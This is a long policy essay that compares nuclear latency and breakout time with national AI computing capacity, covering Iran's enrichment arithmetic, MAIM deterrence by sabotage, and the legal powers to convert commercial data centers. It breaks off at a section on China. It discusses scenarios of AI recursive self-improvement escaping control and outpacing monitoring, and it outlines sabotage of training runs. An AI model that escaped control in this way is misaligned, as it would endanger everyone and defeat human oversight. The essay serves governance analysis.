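# National Computing Capacity as Latent Capacity for a Superintelligence Breakout

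## Background: nuclear latency and AI computing power

Nuclear latency is a country's capacity to build nuclear weapons that it has not built. Much of that capacity can come from ordinary industry, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for a bomb. Computing power may give countries a similar latent capacity in artificial intelligence (AI). Companies and governments are building chip factories and data centers, mostly for economic reasons, but a state could use the same facilities for a fast, concentrated attempt at superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers who study nuclear proliferation have spent decades asking how close a country is to a weapon it has not built, and how long its rivals would have to react if it decided to build one. They have a working vocabulary for this, though they still disagree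 about parts of it.

### Latency, hedging and the threshold

"Latent" here means present but inactive, as in everyday use. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), an article on Iran's nuclear program, treats latency as a spectrum that runs from countries with a uranium mine and a small research reactor to countries with large enrichment plants, expertise in the relevant explosives, and missiles that could carry a warhead. Latency in this sense measures capability, not intent. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for capabilities that accumulate in a peaceful program or a military program with another purpose, without any plan for a weapons option. The broader sense suits AI better, because outsiders can often count machines long before they can establish why somebody bought them.

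A state hedges when it deliberately keeps or builds latency so that it can decide later whether to acquire the weapon. The idea owes much to Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002). Forecasters in the 1960s had expected dozens of nuclear-armed states, and Levite set out to explain why these never appeared. Part of the explanation was that many governments had neither raced for the bomb nor renounced it, but had kept the option open.

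A threshold state is closer still to having a nuclear weapon. Levite and Dalton define it as one that could acquire at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. Their requirements include fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction), the ability to turn it into a warhead, a means of delivery, armed forces able to handle the weapon, and a strategy for holding the position in the meantime. In their view, a state that has made the cores and components and only needs to assemble them has passed the threshold. India and Pakistan were in that position during the 1990s.

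The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) leaves legal room for nuclear latency. It forbids its non-nuclear members to manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons, but it does not define manufacturing, and it lets a member withdraw on ninety days' notice. Levite and Dalton argue that the negotiators understood this gap and that some states would not have joined without it.

The term "breakout" comes from the same treaty. In the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, Simon Henderson explains that it has a legal meaning, breaking out of NPT commitments, and a technical one, reaching a weapons capability before diplomacy or force can stop it. Breakout time is the interval between a state's decision to break out and its reaching that capability. In the Iranian debate, analysts almost always used an earlier endpoint, the point at which Iran would have enough fissile material for one bomb.

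*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) presents a dataset on nuclear latency from 1939 to 2012, based on plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. In that period, 31 countries developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs. Ten of them went on to acquire arsenals, and the other 21 stayed latent or gave the capacity up. The count is less informative about how close each country came to a weapon. The political scientist Scott Sagan had warned in 2010 that any general measure of nuclear latency was probably "a chimera", because latency depends on too many technical and political conditions.

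Intent is even harder to measure. Levite (2019) concluded in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* that intelligence estimates, and many later academic studies, were skewed toward alarm because analysts saw nuclear activity and inferred a desire for weapons where there was little or none.

### Three kinds of hedging

The political scientist Vipin Narang tried to avoid the measurement problem by asking how states pursue the bomb instead of how close they are to it. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) treated hedging as one of four strategies. His later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, divided hedging into three types, which Shaw (2022) describes in a review, *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*. Narang derives these types from a short series of questions about the state's situation.

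Narang expects *technical hedging* from a state that faces no acute threat to its security. The state develops relevant technology, and its attitude to the bomb is "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never". If the state faces such a threat but a great power has formally promised to protect it, Narang expects *insurance hedging*. The state shortens the time it would need to build a bomb and makes clear that it would build one if something specific happened, typically the loss of its protector. A threatened state without a protector is a *hard hedger* if its political class has not agreed on wanting the bomb. It has many of the pieces in place and lacks only the political decision. Once its political class agrees, the state actively pursues the bomb, whether openly, in secret or under the shelter of a tolerant great power.

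*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* classifies Iran from 2023 to 2025 as a hard hedger. Iran could produce weapons-grade uranium, had done theoretical work on weapons, and had worked on missiles to carry them. Its politicians openly debated whether to build the bomb.

The scheme is hardest for an outside observer to apply at its lower end, because technical hedging and innocent industrial development can produce the same plants, staffed by the same engineers. The difference lies in what a few officials intend, and they may still be undecided.

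### Japan

Japan is the standard example of a latent nuclear state, and Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) call it the clearest case in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*. It built a large civilian nuclear industry, accumulated significant stocks of separated plutonium and acquired the industrial capacity to build weapons quickly, while remaining formally non-nuclear. The plutonium comes from chemically reprocessing spent reactor fuel, which has a civilian rationale because reactors can burn the recovered material. Levite and Dalton date Japan's technical capabilities to the 1970s and think it could probably develop nuclear weapons within months.

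They also find little public evidence that Tokyo has active plans for a weapons option, which by their definitions would put Japan nearer to latency than to hedging. Narang disagrees and treats Japan as the model insurance hedger. According to Shaw, Japanese leaders of all parties have mentioned the possibility of going nuclear whenever the country's security environment was disturbed, and each time Washington has reaffirmed that its own arsenal protects Japan. Satoshi Morimoto used the phrase "latent deterrent" while he was defense minister. On this reading, Japan's nuclear power industry has given it diplomatic leverage for half a century, though it has never built a weapon.

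Narang's argument better describes how Japanese politicians have talked, but this does not show that Japan built its reprocessing plants for that purpose. A country can acquire a capability for economic reasons and discover its strategic uses later, and the order may matter little to a rival estimating the danger.

### The arithmetic of the one-year breakout time

The best-known use of breakout time in policy is the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, six powers and the European Union, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The United States wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. That time is estimated mostly by dividing the enrichment work required by the rate at which Iran's centrifuges could do it.

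Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the fissile isotope U-235, and a standard weapon needs about 90 percent. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so that the slightly lighter U-235 can be drawn off, a little at a time, through long chains of machines called cascades. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). If *W* is the work needed for one bomb, *N* the number of centrifuges and *s* the yearly output of each, then

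breakout time in years = *W* / (*N* × *s*)

*W* comes from physics. Every kilogram of feed leaves the cascade either as enriched product or as depleted waste ("tails"), so the U-235 has to balance. The separative work is the value of the product plus the value of the tails minus the value of the feed, where the value of a kilogram with U-235 fraction *x* is (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)). Henderson, using a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, gives the result for tails of 0.4 percent: 170.42 SWU for each kilogram of 90 percent uranium made from natural feed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, reckons 25 kilograms of U-235 to a bomb, or about 28 kilograms of 90 percent uranium. Multiplying gives a little under 4,800 SWU. (Some analysts take the 25 kilograms to mean the 90 percent material itself, which lowers the total by about a tenth.)

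Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, rounded the requirement to 5,000 SWU in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015). Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, had been delivering between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. The deal allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 of them. At 1 SWU each,

5,000 / (5,060 × 1) ≈ 0.99 years

At 0.75 SWU the same machines would need about sixteen months.

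This assumes that Iran starts from natural uranium, but a country with a stock of partly enriched material can start from that instead. Garwin's spreadsheet gives only 63.29 SWU per kilogram of weapons-grade product when the feed is uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, the level the deal permitted. Nearly two thirds of the work is already done by that point. Most of the work comes early because there is so much unwanted material to remove at the start. A kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 288 kilograms of natural feed but only about 27 kilograms of feed at 3.67 percent. By 19.75 percent, about nine tenths of the work is done.

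Heinonen's estimates from early 2015, when Iran had between 7.5 and 8 tons of low-enriched gas, show the effect of the stockpile.

| Operating IR-1 centrifuges | From natural uranium | With low-enriched stock |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 6–7 months | 3 months |
| 18,000 | about 3 months | 4–6 weeks |
| 6,500 | about 9 months | 7–8 months (stock cut to 500 kg) |

This is why the deal capped the stockpile as well as the machines. The limit was 300 kilograms of gas enriched to 3.67 percent, which contains about 200 kilograms of uranium, or roughly a quarter of the feed for one bomb. Starting from that stock reduces the total work to about 4,000 SWU, which would take 5,060 machines between nine and ten months.

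*Coming Up Short*, a simplified model published in 2026 by a participant in the Iran debate, shows how the estimate reaches a full year. In the model, Iran uses its permitted centrifuges, adds two cascades a month and takes seven months to accumulate a ton of low-enriched uranium. Enriching that to weapons grade takes just under two more months. The total is again about nine months, and reconfiguring the cascades for the higher enrichment level extends it toward twelve. The Belfer Center's guide to the agreement, *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, likewise bases the estimate on the IR-1's observed performance, which is several times below its theoretical capacity, and on cascades that were not arranged for making weapons-grade material. Some outside experts thought Iran could cut a few months or more from the total by improving the centrifuges' performance, rearranging the cascades and reinstalling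 machines from storage.

In 2015, Iran kept about 13,000 centrifuges in storage beyond the ones it was running or had left in place, and critics thought it absurd to leave them out of the breakout calculation. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* replied that Iran had installed only about 5,000 and then 6,000 centrifuges in its two fastest years, that machines installed carelessly tend to break, and that inspectors would have noticed. This reply was fair for the IR-1 but is weaker now. *Coming Up Short* reruns its model with modern machines of about 6 SWU each, installed at Iran's 2025 rate of six cascades a month. With the same limits on stock and starting capacity, the breakout time is only four to five months. Even removing every centrifuge and all the enriched uranium would lengthen it to only six or seven months. How fast a country can add capacity after deciding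 to break out can therefore matter more than how much it has when it decides.

### What the year left out

The one-year estimate covers only the time Iran would have needed to produce enough gas for one bomb. Iran would still have had to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble it with explosives and detonators and, for a usable weapon, fit it onto a missile. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) reports that former American officials put this work at about a year, while a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 put the whole path to a bomb at about two years. A single untested device would also have been of little value relative to the risk, and a state that wanted several would need several times the material. The published estimate is therefore shorter than the time needed to build a useful arsenal.

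The division above covers declared plants under inspection. American intelligence agencies judged that if Iran sought a weapon, it would more likely use hidden facilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. Analysts call this "sneak-out". A hidden program would probably take longer, since the state would have to duplicate parts of its fuel cycle secretly, but its rivals might not know it had begun. Western intelligence services have a mixed record of finding such programs. They discovered Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow before any centrifuges were installed, but were surprised by a reactor in Syria and an advanced centrifuge plant in North Korea.

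How easily a country can hide nuclear weapons work also depends on what the work involves. Handling nuclear material leaves traces, while design work and non-nuclear tests leave few. The Belfer Center guide contrasts two Iranian sites. At the Kalaye Electric Company, inspectors found particles of enriched uranium even though Iran had had more than six months to clean up. At Lavisan-Shian, a suspected research site, Iran bulldozed the buildings and put in a garden and a playground, and inspectors found nothing.

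Breakout time also leaves out intent. It measures what a country could do, so a better model would not fix the omission. Between 2019 and 2020, Iran's estimated breakout time fell from about a year to between three and six months, but the Arms Control Association saw no sign that Tehran had moved closer to deciding to build a bomb.

### The warning margin

A year was never valuable in itself. Washington wanted it because it seemed long enough to notice a violation and then do something about it. Heinonen made the point explicitly by treating breakout time as something to be divided between detection and action. Put as a subtraction, this gives the warning margin:

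warning margin = breakout time − detection time − response time

Rivals can stop the attempt if the margin is positive. If it is negative, the state gets the capability before they can finish responding, no matter how long the estimated breakout time was.

Heinonen's estimates supply the detection times for the formula. If Iran didn't conceal the work, inspectors would notice within about two weeks and the IAEA's board would need another one or two to act, for a total of about one month. If Iran did conceal it, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyze, and a second round and clarifications would add at least another month. If sanctions, diplomacy or a military operation needed six months to take effect (an illustrative figure), a twelve-month breakout time would leave a margin of five months in the open case and three in the concealed one.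 With the three-month breakout time that Iran had before the deal, detection in the concealed case would take all three months, leaving a margin of minus six months.

Two countries with the same breakout time can thus pose quite different dangers. A rival can also widen the margin without disabling any centrifuges, by placing inspectors or preparing its response in advance. Whether a thin margin deters rivals or tempts them to strike early is disputed, and Israel and the United States did bomb Iran's nuclear program in June 2025.

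### Computing power for AI

The term "latency" has already spread from nuclear policy to AI. Ward-Jackson and McBride urge European governments to maintain "AI latency", the ability to build a good-enough model quickly if foreign suppliers cut Europe off. Their plan aims for resilience, with models some way behind the leading systems. A breakout toward superintelligence would instead aim to get ahead of everyone, and it would use much more compute (chips, the data centers that hold them and the electricity they use).

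Modern AI systems are neural networks, very large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Their arithmetic is simple and repetitive, mainly multiplication and addition, and AI chips do enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. A single operation is called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. An AI data center houses thousands of these chips, sometimes hundreds of thousands, connected by fast links, along with power and cooling equipment.

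*Training* makes or improves a model. In the first stage, the computer feeds the network a vast amount of text, has it predict what comes next and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Later stages reward it for solving problems or carrying out tasks. *Inference* is running the finished model, whether for customers or researchers. Many chips can do either job, and the two now overlap because training by reward requires the model to make huge numbers of attempts, each of which is inference.

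The size of a training run can be estimated much as one estimates enrichment work. A common rule of thumb for the text-prediction stage is six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Take a model with one trillion parameters, all in use for every token, and thirty trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A chip rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of a leading AI chip of 2022, might achieve 40 percent of its rating in practice. A hundred thousand of them would finish the run in about 52 days. As with centrifuges, the time equals the work required divided by the product of the number of machines and the output of each.

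The same data center could then run the model. Inference takes roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token, and chips usually run it less efficiently than training. At a tenth of the training efficiency, those hundred thousand chips would produce about two million tokens a second, enough for 20,000 copies of the model each writing 100 tokens a second. These are round numbers for a hypothetical system, but they show how a stock of chips can also supply a kind of labor.

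The comparison with uranium is weaker for *W*. Physics fixes the separative work needed to produce a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium for a given feed and tails. But the FLOP needed to reach a given level of AI ability keep falling as researchers find better training methods, data and network designs, a trend called *algorithmic progress*. If new methods halve the requirement, the same chips can do the job in half the time, as if the country had twice as many. Nobody knows how many FLOP superintelligence would require.

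AI could also speed up that progress. Researchers already use models to write code, run experiments and look for improvements, so a better model can shorten the work on its successor. If human researchers alone need twelve months for the first major step, and each new model doubles the pace of research, the second step takes six months and the third takes three. Any number of these steps would take less than two years in total. Enriched uranium, by contrast, does not help to design a better centrifuge.

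The objection is that ideas get harder to find. If each step also takes twice as much research as the last, the doublings cancel out and each step again takes twelve months. Experiments may also limit the pace, because 20,000 AI researchers still have to wait for chips to test their ideas on, and running the researchers takes chips too. The loop's speed therefore depends partly on how much computing power a country can give it.

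## Carrying the nuclear concepts over to AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the best-known attempt to apply nuclear strategy to AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They want governments to deter rivals from racing to superintelligence, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and stay competitive, partly by making AI chips at home. Making chips at home conflicts with deterring a race, because new chip factories add to the capacity that a race would use.

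### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence has a reason to stop the project whether or not the rival can control the system. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly", a military lead so large that other countries' nuclear weapons no longer protect them. Hendrycks and colleagues think the state could stop the project, because AI projects are easy to spy on and to damage. Its agents might pressure insiders to tamper with training data or with a chip factory. Its hackers might quietly spoil a training run or, more openly, attack the cooling system or a nearby power plant. Bombing the data center would be one of its last options. A government that expects these attacks has little to gain from a bid for dominance, so the paper predicts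 a standoff, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers.

MAIM is less like mutual assured destruction than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction works through retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM a state acts before its rival has finished building its model. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, where they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program and call it preemption. "Preventive strike" would be more accurate in most cases, since an unfinished model is a future danger and not an imminent attack. MAIM therefore resembles the long argument over Iran's breakout time more than the Cold War standoff between two armed superpowers.

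*Superintelligence Strategy* mainly aims to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no humans involved. It does not call for states to sabotage every AI project. It imagines a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times, which in theory equals a million researchers. Even if progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

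Whether the result would be a strategic monopoly is uncertain. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is a collection of papers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI could not give a country a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could test such a strike in advance and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from networks. Karl Mueller's paper in the same collection argues that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly feared a monopoly might still attack to prevent one.

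### Building the capacity at home

The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* is about terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would license sales of high-end chips, track the chips and stop smuggling, much as they try to do with enriched uranium.

The competitiveness part covers drones, immigration and law as well as chips, but the chips matter most here. The West depends on Taiwan for its best AI chips, and Hendrycks and colleagues report that many analysts see at least a ten percent chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade. An invasion would hurt the West's AI industry much more than China's, because China has been spending heavily on its own factories. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want Western governments to subsidize chip factories at home. They also expect a country's economic power to depend on how many AI chips it has, and they count the added supply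 from these factories as a benefit.

They compare this investment to Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. The comparison is awkward for a strategy of restraint, since that uranium was used in the Hiroshima bomb. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument, has the same problem. It recommends treating AI chips "more like uranium" and in the next paragraph calls for more American chip manufacturing. The full paper recommends investing in chip factories and also treats them as a possible target for sabotage.

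The authors partly resolve this by proposing to deter a particular use of chips without limiting how many a country has. A data center that serves consumers would be acceptable and one running a recursion would not, and inspections would help tell them apart. The authors also see chip production as a safer outlet for rivalry, because superpowers could compete to make more chips instead of each trying to be the only one with capable AI.

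This works only if rivals can always notice a change of use and respond before it produces an advantage, and the paper does not work out how the warning margin changes as the stock of chips grows. More chips can run more automated researchers, which should shorten the breakout time, though perhaps not by much. In the paper's example, a million researchers speed up progress only tenfold, so doubling the number might add little. But the paper gives no estimate, and without one it is hard to say how much chip-building could happen before its proposed deterrence fails. The economic argument requires the stock to grow, but the Taiwan argument does not, since a country can protect its supply by moving production without increasing the world total.

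Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, start from similar premises but reach nearly the opposite advice on capacity. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to work on frontier AI, the most capable systems. In their view, a key challenge for deterrence by sabotage is that states have to detect and respond to a dangerous project within the shortest breakout time any country has, which means the warning margin has to be positive. Better monitoring would help, but they suggest that countries could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centers and chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Governments are unlikely to scrap profitable data centers any time soon. Still, if capacity shortens the breakout time, removing it would widen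 the margin, and a plan to build more capacity needs some other way to protect that margin.

### The case against a crash project

Hendrycks and colleagues are much clearer that they oppose a national crash project. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine the government using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to send AI chips to a compound in the desert. Satellites would easily find the compound, and missiles could reach it. Staffing would also be a problem, because more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and excluding them would send their talent abroad.

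"Superintelligence Strategy" maps the possible outcomes of an American superintelligence project as a tree. China either sabotages the project or holds back. If it holds back, one of the two countries gets ahead, and the leader may lose control of its AI's recursive self-improvement, which the paper treats as the end of humanity. If the United States leads and keeps control, it may still fail to get a decisive weapon. The balance of power would then have barely changed, but China would still regard the attempt as a severe escalation. Only one outcome gives the United States the dominance it wanted. The tree has no probabilities, so the paper's conclusion that extreme escalation is the typical result rests on a judgment of how China would react.

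That judgment is plausible for a project as conspicuous as the one they describe. But a country with enough commercial data centers might not need the compound. It could start by changing what its existing machines do, which would be much less visible. Their case is therefore stronger against an open breakout than against a country that accumulates the means for one and waits.

### "AI latency" for Europe

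The European proposal for "AI latency" is much more modest. Ward-Jackson and McBride think Europe cannot afford to compete with the leading American and Chinese developers. They cite an estimate that a fully independent European set of digital technologies would cost $300 billion and take ten years. Instead, they suggest that a coalition of willing governments become good at adapting open-weight models, which others can run and modify because the weights are published. Singapore has done this with its SEA-LION program, which builds on American and Chinese models. The coalition would also share data and computing power, develop its own engineers and get government offices used to switching suppliers.

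Members would agree beforehand on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions or the loss of online access to foreign models. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, the alliance's promise of collective defense, that would trigger the building of a full-scale model. This resembles what Narang calls insurance hedging, because Europe would depend on a foreign supplier, keep the ability to build a substitute and announce what would make it do so.

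A rival would have little reason to attack a data center to stop Europe from getting a substitute that only has to be "good enough", because American companies already sell something better. A country attempting a superintelligence breakout would have to overtake those companies, and it could not rely on published weights for a system that does not exist yet. Latency is specific to a capability, so a country can have plenty of it for a replacement chatbot and almost none for superintelligence.

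### What a breakout time for AI would measure

Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, several of them about "compute breakout time", the time an actor would need to carry out some prohibited AI activity. This definition is close to the legal sense of breakout in the nuclear treaty, because it assumes an agreement to break. It also allows for several breakout times, depending on the activity. They ask how long China or North Korea would need to produce a chip comparable to Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, and how long a covert data center would take. They also ask whether performance would fall by a factor of 1.3 or 5 if a country had to use older chip factories, and how fast production could grow if a government offered a trillion-dollar contract.

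A country with no chip industry would have to go through all these stages. One with large data centers could skip most of them, much as Iran could skip most of the enrichment work by starting from low-enriched uranium. The worst case is a country that already has AI capable of automating AI research. Barnett and Scher think its breakout time might be very short even with limited compute. In that case, dismantling data centers would not be enough, and countries might have to delete their best models and go back to weaker ones. Verifying the deletion would be difficult because a copy of a model is only a file.

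### Where the comparison with fissile material fails

Comparisons between chips and nuclear material are common. The survey *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) includes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a proposal modeled on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Under O'Keefe's proposal, participating countries would regulate advanced AI, share its benefits and restrict outsiders' access to key inputs. But writers disagree about how the nuclear concepts map onto AI. Hendrycks and colleagues liken chips to enriched uranium and chip-making to enrichment, while *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens chips to uranium and training to enrichment.

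For estimating breakout time, comparing chips to centrifuges is more useful than comparing them to uranium, because chips and centrifuges are durable machines that are not used up the way uranium is in a bomb. A data center that has trained one model can run it or train another. The uranium comparison is good enough for export controls, where it mainly matters that the item is scarce, physical and trackable.

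AI chips earn money in civilian use before any breakout. Enrichment plants can too, but most power reactors need uranium enriched to less than five percent, so a country that enriches to 90 percent can offer few civilian explanations. Civilian demand for AI has no similar cutoff, since customers will pay for the most capable models they can get. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Perry World House and RAND, contrast nuclear technology, which has observable infrastructure in a narrow niche, with AI, whose civilian and military uses are often functionally identical.

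The concept of latency still applies despite this difference, and may even fit AI better, because commercial revenue pays for the capacity and for replacing the chips as they age. The concept of hedging is harder to apply, because a government can get the option to break out without meaning to, and one that does want it can give a true commercial explanation for the capacity. Outsiders who had trouble distinguishing technical hedging from industrial development in the nuclear case will have more trouble with AI.

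AI can also speed up its own development in a way that enrichment cannot, and a country can jump ahead by stealing a better model, which only requires copying it. Breakout time is still meaningful, but it no longer depends only on the number of machines. An estimate also needs to include the quality of the models a country already has, and it can become outdated even if no one installs a new chip.

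It is also hard to know when a breakout has succeeded. A nuclear test is hard to dispute, and inspectors can weigh uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AGI has "no clear finish line" because systems master some difficult tasks long before some easy ones. They recommend watching for specific abilities, including fully autonomous AI research. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House and RAND collection, thinks this uncertain period is the most dangerous part of the race, since AI has no equivalent of a missile count and each side has to guess where the other stands.

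Choosing an earlier endpoint would partly solve this problem, as analysts of Iran did when they chose enough material for one bomb. A recursion could be that endpoint for superintelligence, but it is less exact because companies already use AI in their research and full autonomy is a matter of degree. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit by taking down the power grid.

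Even a vague marker must come early enough for rivals to act on it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that such schemes assume there is some level of AI progress that outsiders can monitor and interrupt in time. Its author, David Abecassis, has argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. If rivals needed one month to notice a recursion and another to disable it (illustrative figures), a six-month recursion would leave them four months to spare, but a two-week recursion would be over before they noticed it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states would need an earlier red line if the recursion were fast.

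The idea of a threshold state fits the United States and China poorly. A nuclear threshold state has stopped short of building a weapon and would have to decide to continue. In the United States and China, developers are already working at the frontier, and Hendrycks and colleagues count several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" that aim at superintelligence. A breakout in either country would be a sudden acceleration of existing work. Rivals would have to detect that acceleration amid already rapid growth, and they could not treat the absence of a breakout as restraint. Threshold status makes more sense for countries that have large data centers and skilled engineers but no frontier program.

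The rivals are also in a different position. Israel and the United States already had nuclear weapons when they worried that Iran would build them, and ten countries had built them before. Nobody has built superintelligence, so each leading country could attempt a breakout while watching for one by the other, and neither knows how much work remains. The warning margin still applies, but it has to be calculated for a breakout by either country, and both breakout times are very uncertain.

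Finally, companies own most of the compute. Power companies also own Japan's reactors, but they have no plans of their own to build a bomb. Most leading AI companies do plan for a recursion, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, who quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A company might begin a recursion for commercial reasons before its government had decided anything. On treaties, Barnett and Scher similarly argue that even if the United States and China could promise not to seek dominance over each other, they might still rush to superintelligence for the money.

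Measures of capacity apply no matter who owns the machines. Narang's types of hedging are harder to apply because they sort countries by what their political leaders want, and in AI those leaders may not control the decision that matters. If the government does not own the machines, this could also delay a national project, since it would first have to obtain the machines, the models and the cooperation of the staff.

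## Turning commercial data centers into one national project

Conversion means redirecting compute from commercial uses to one national AI project. It is the quickest way for a government to get a lot of computing power, because the chips are already running. The government would have to find legal authority, clear customers off the machines, bring in the best models and the people who understand them, connect the sites and give the chips useful work. It might also convert data centers after an attack, to concentrate whatever compute survived.

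### Who owns the chips and what they run

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The total passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). It is now much higher, since Broadcom shipped an estimated 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

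According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters as of May 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own much of the American capacity, and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented theirs. A president who wanted most of the country's AI compute would therefore have to deal with perhaps a dozen companies.

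None of those companies publishes a current breakdown of how it divides its chips between customers, research and training. Figures reported for OpenAI in 2024 suggest that roughly $5 billion of its $7 billion compute bill went to research and training and $2 billion to running models for users. Less than half of the research money went to the final training runs of released models, and more went to experiments. OpenAI's compute spending on research and on users has grown since then, and in October 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) was doubling roughly every month. Cloud companies, by contrast, use many of their chips to serve outside customers or to select posts and advertisements. Most of the research compute a government could gain from conversion would come from those chips, because a leading lab already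 uses much of its own compute for research.

### Legal authority in the United States

The main American tool is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which dates from the Korean War. Title I gives the government two relevant powers. A *priority order* requires a company to fill the government's order before anyone else's. *Allocation* goes further, since the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for defense.

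The law professor Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that priority orders are routine, including for software and IT services. The government has barely used allocation, except to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, so the power is largely untested. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, treats allocation as a tool better kept for an emergency.

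Rozenshtein was writing about Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat in February 2026 to invoke the DPA against Anthropic, which would not allow the military to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The legal dispute depended largely on whether the Pentagon was demanding something Anthropic already sold, because federal rules by default let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply.

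This distinction makes it easier for a government to demand computing hardware than AI models. Cloud companies already rent out AI chips by the hour, so even a huge order for them would be for an existing product. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argued that the government could use the DPA to acquire AI chips for a public cloud. An order to hand over an unreleased model, or to train a new one to the government's specifications, looks more like a demand for a new product, and a court would be more likely to block it.

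Taking nearly all the compute would raise another difficulty, because the president has to find that a material is scarce and essential to defense before using these powers to control its general distribution in the civilian market. The president also has to find that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship. AI chips would probably qualify. Lawyers could also argue that the restriction does not apply to rented computing, because it mentions only "material" and rented computing is a service.

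The DPA does not let the government seize the buildings. Congress let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

The remaining powers are temporary. They lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025, and the law firm Haynes Boone notes that agencies cannot issue new contracts with priority ratings during a lapse. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a stopgap spending law, moved the next expiry from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The stopgap became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Unless Congress acts again, the powers would lapse on December 11.

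A pending bill would renew the act until 2031 but restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0. The restriction would do little to stop a president set on a breakout, because the president can declare a national emergency.

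### China's powers over its companies

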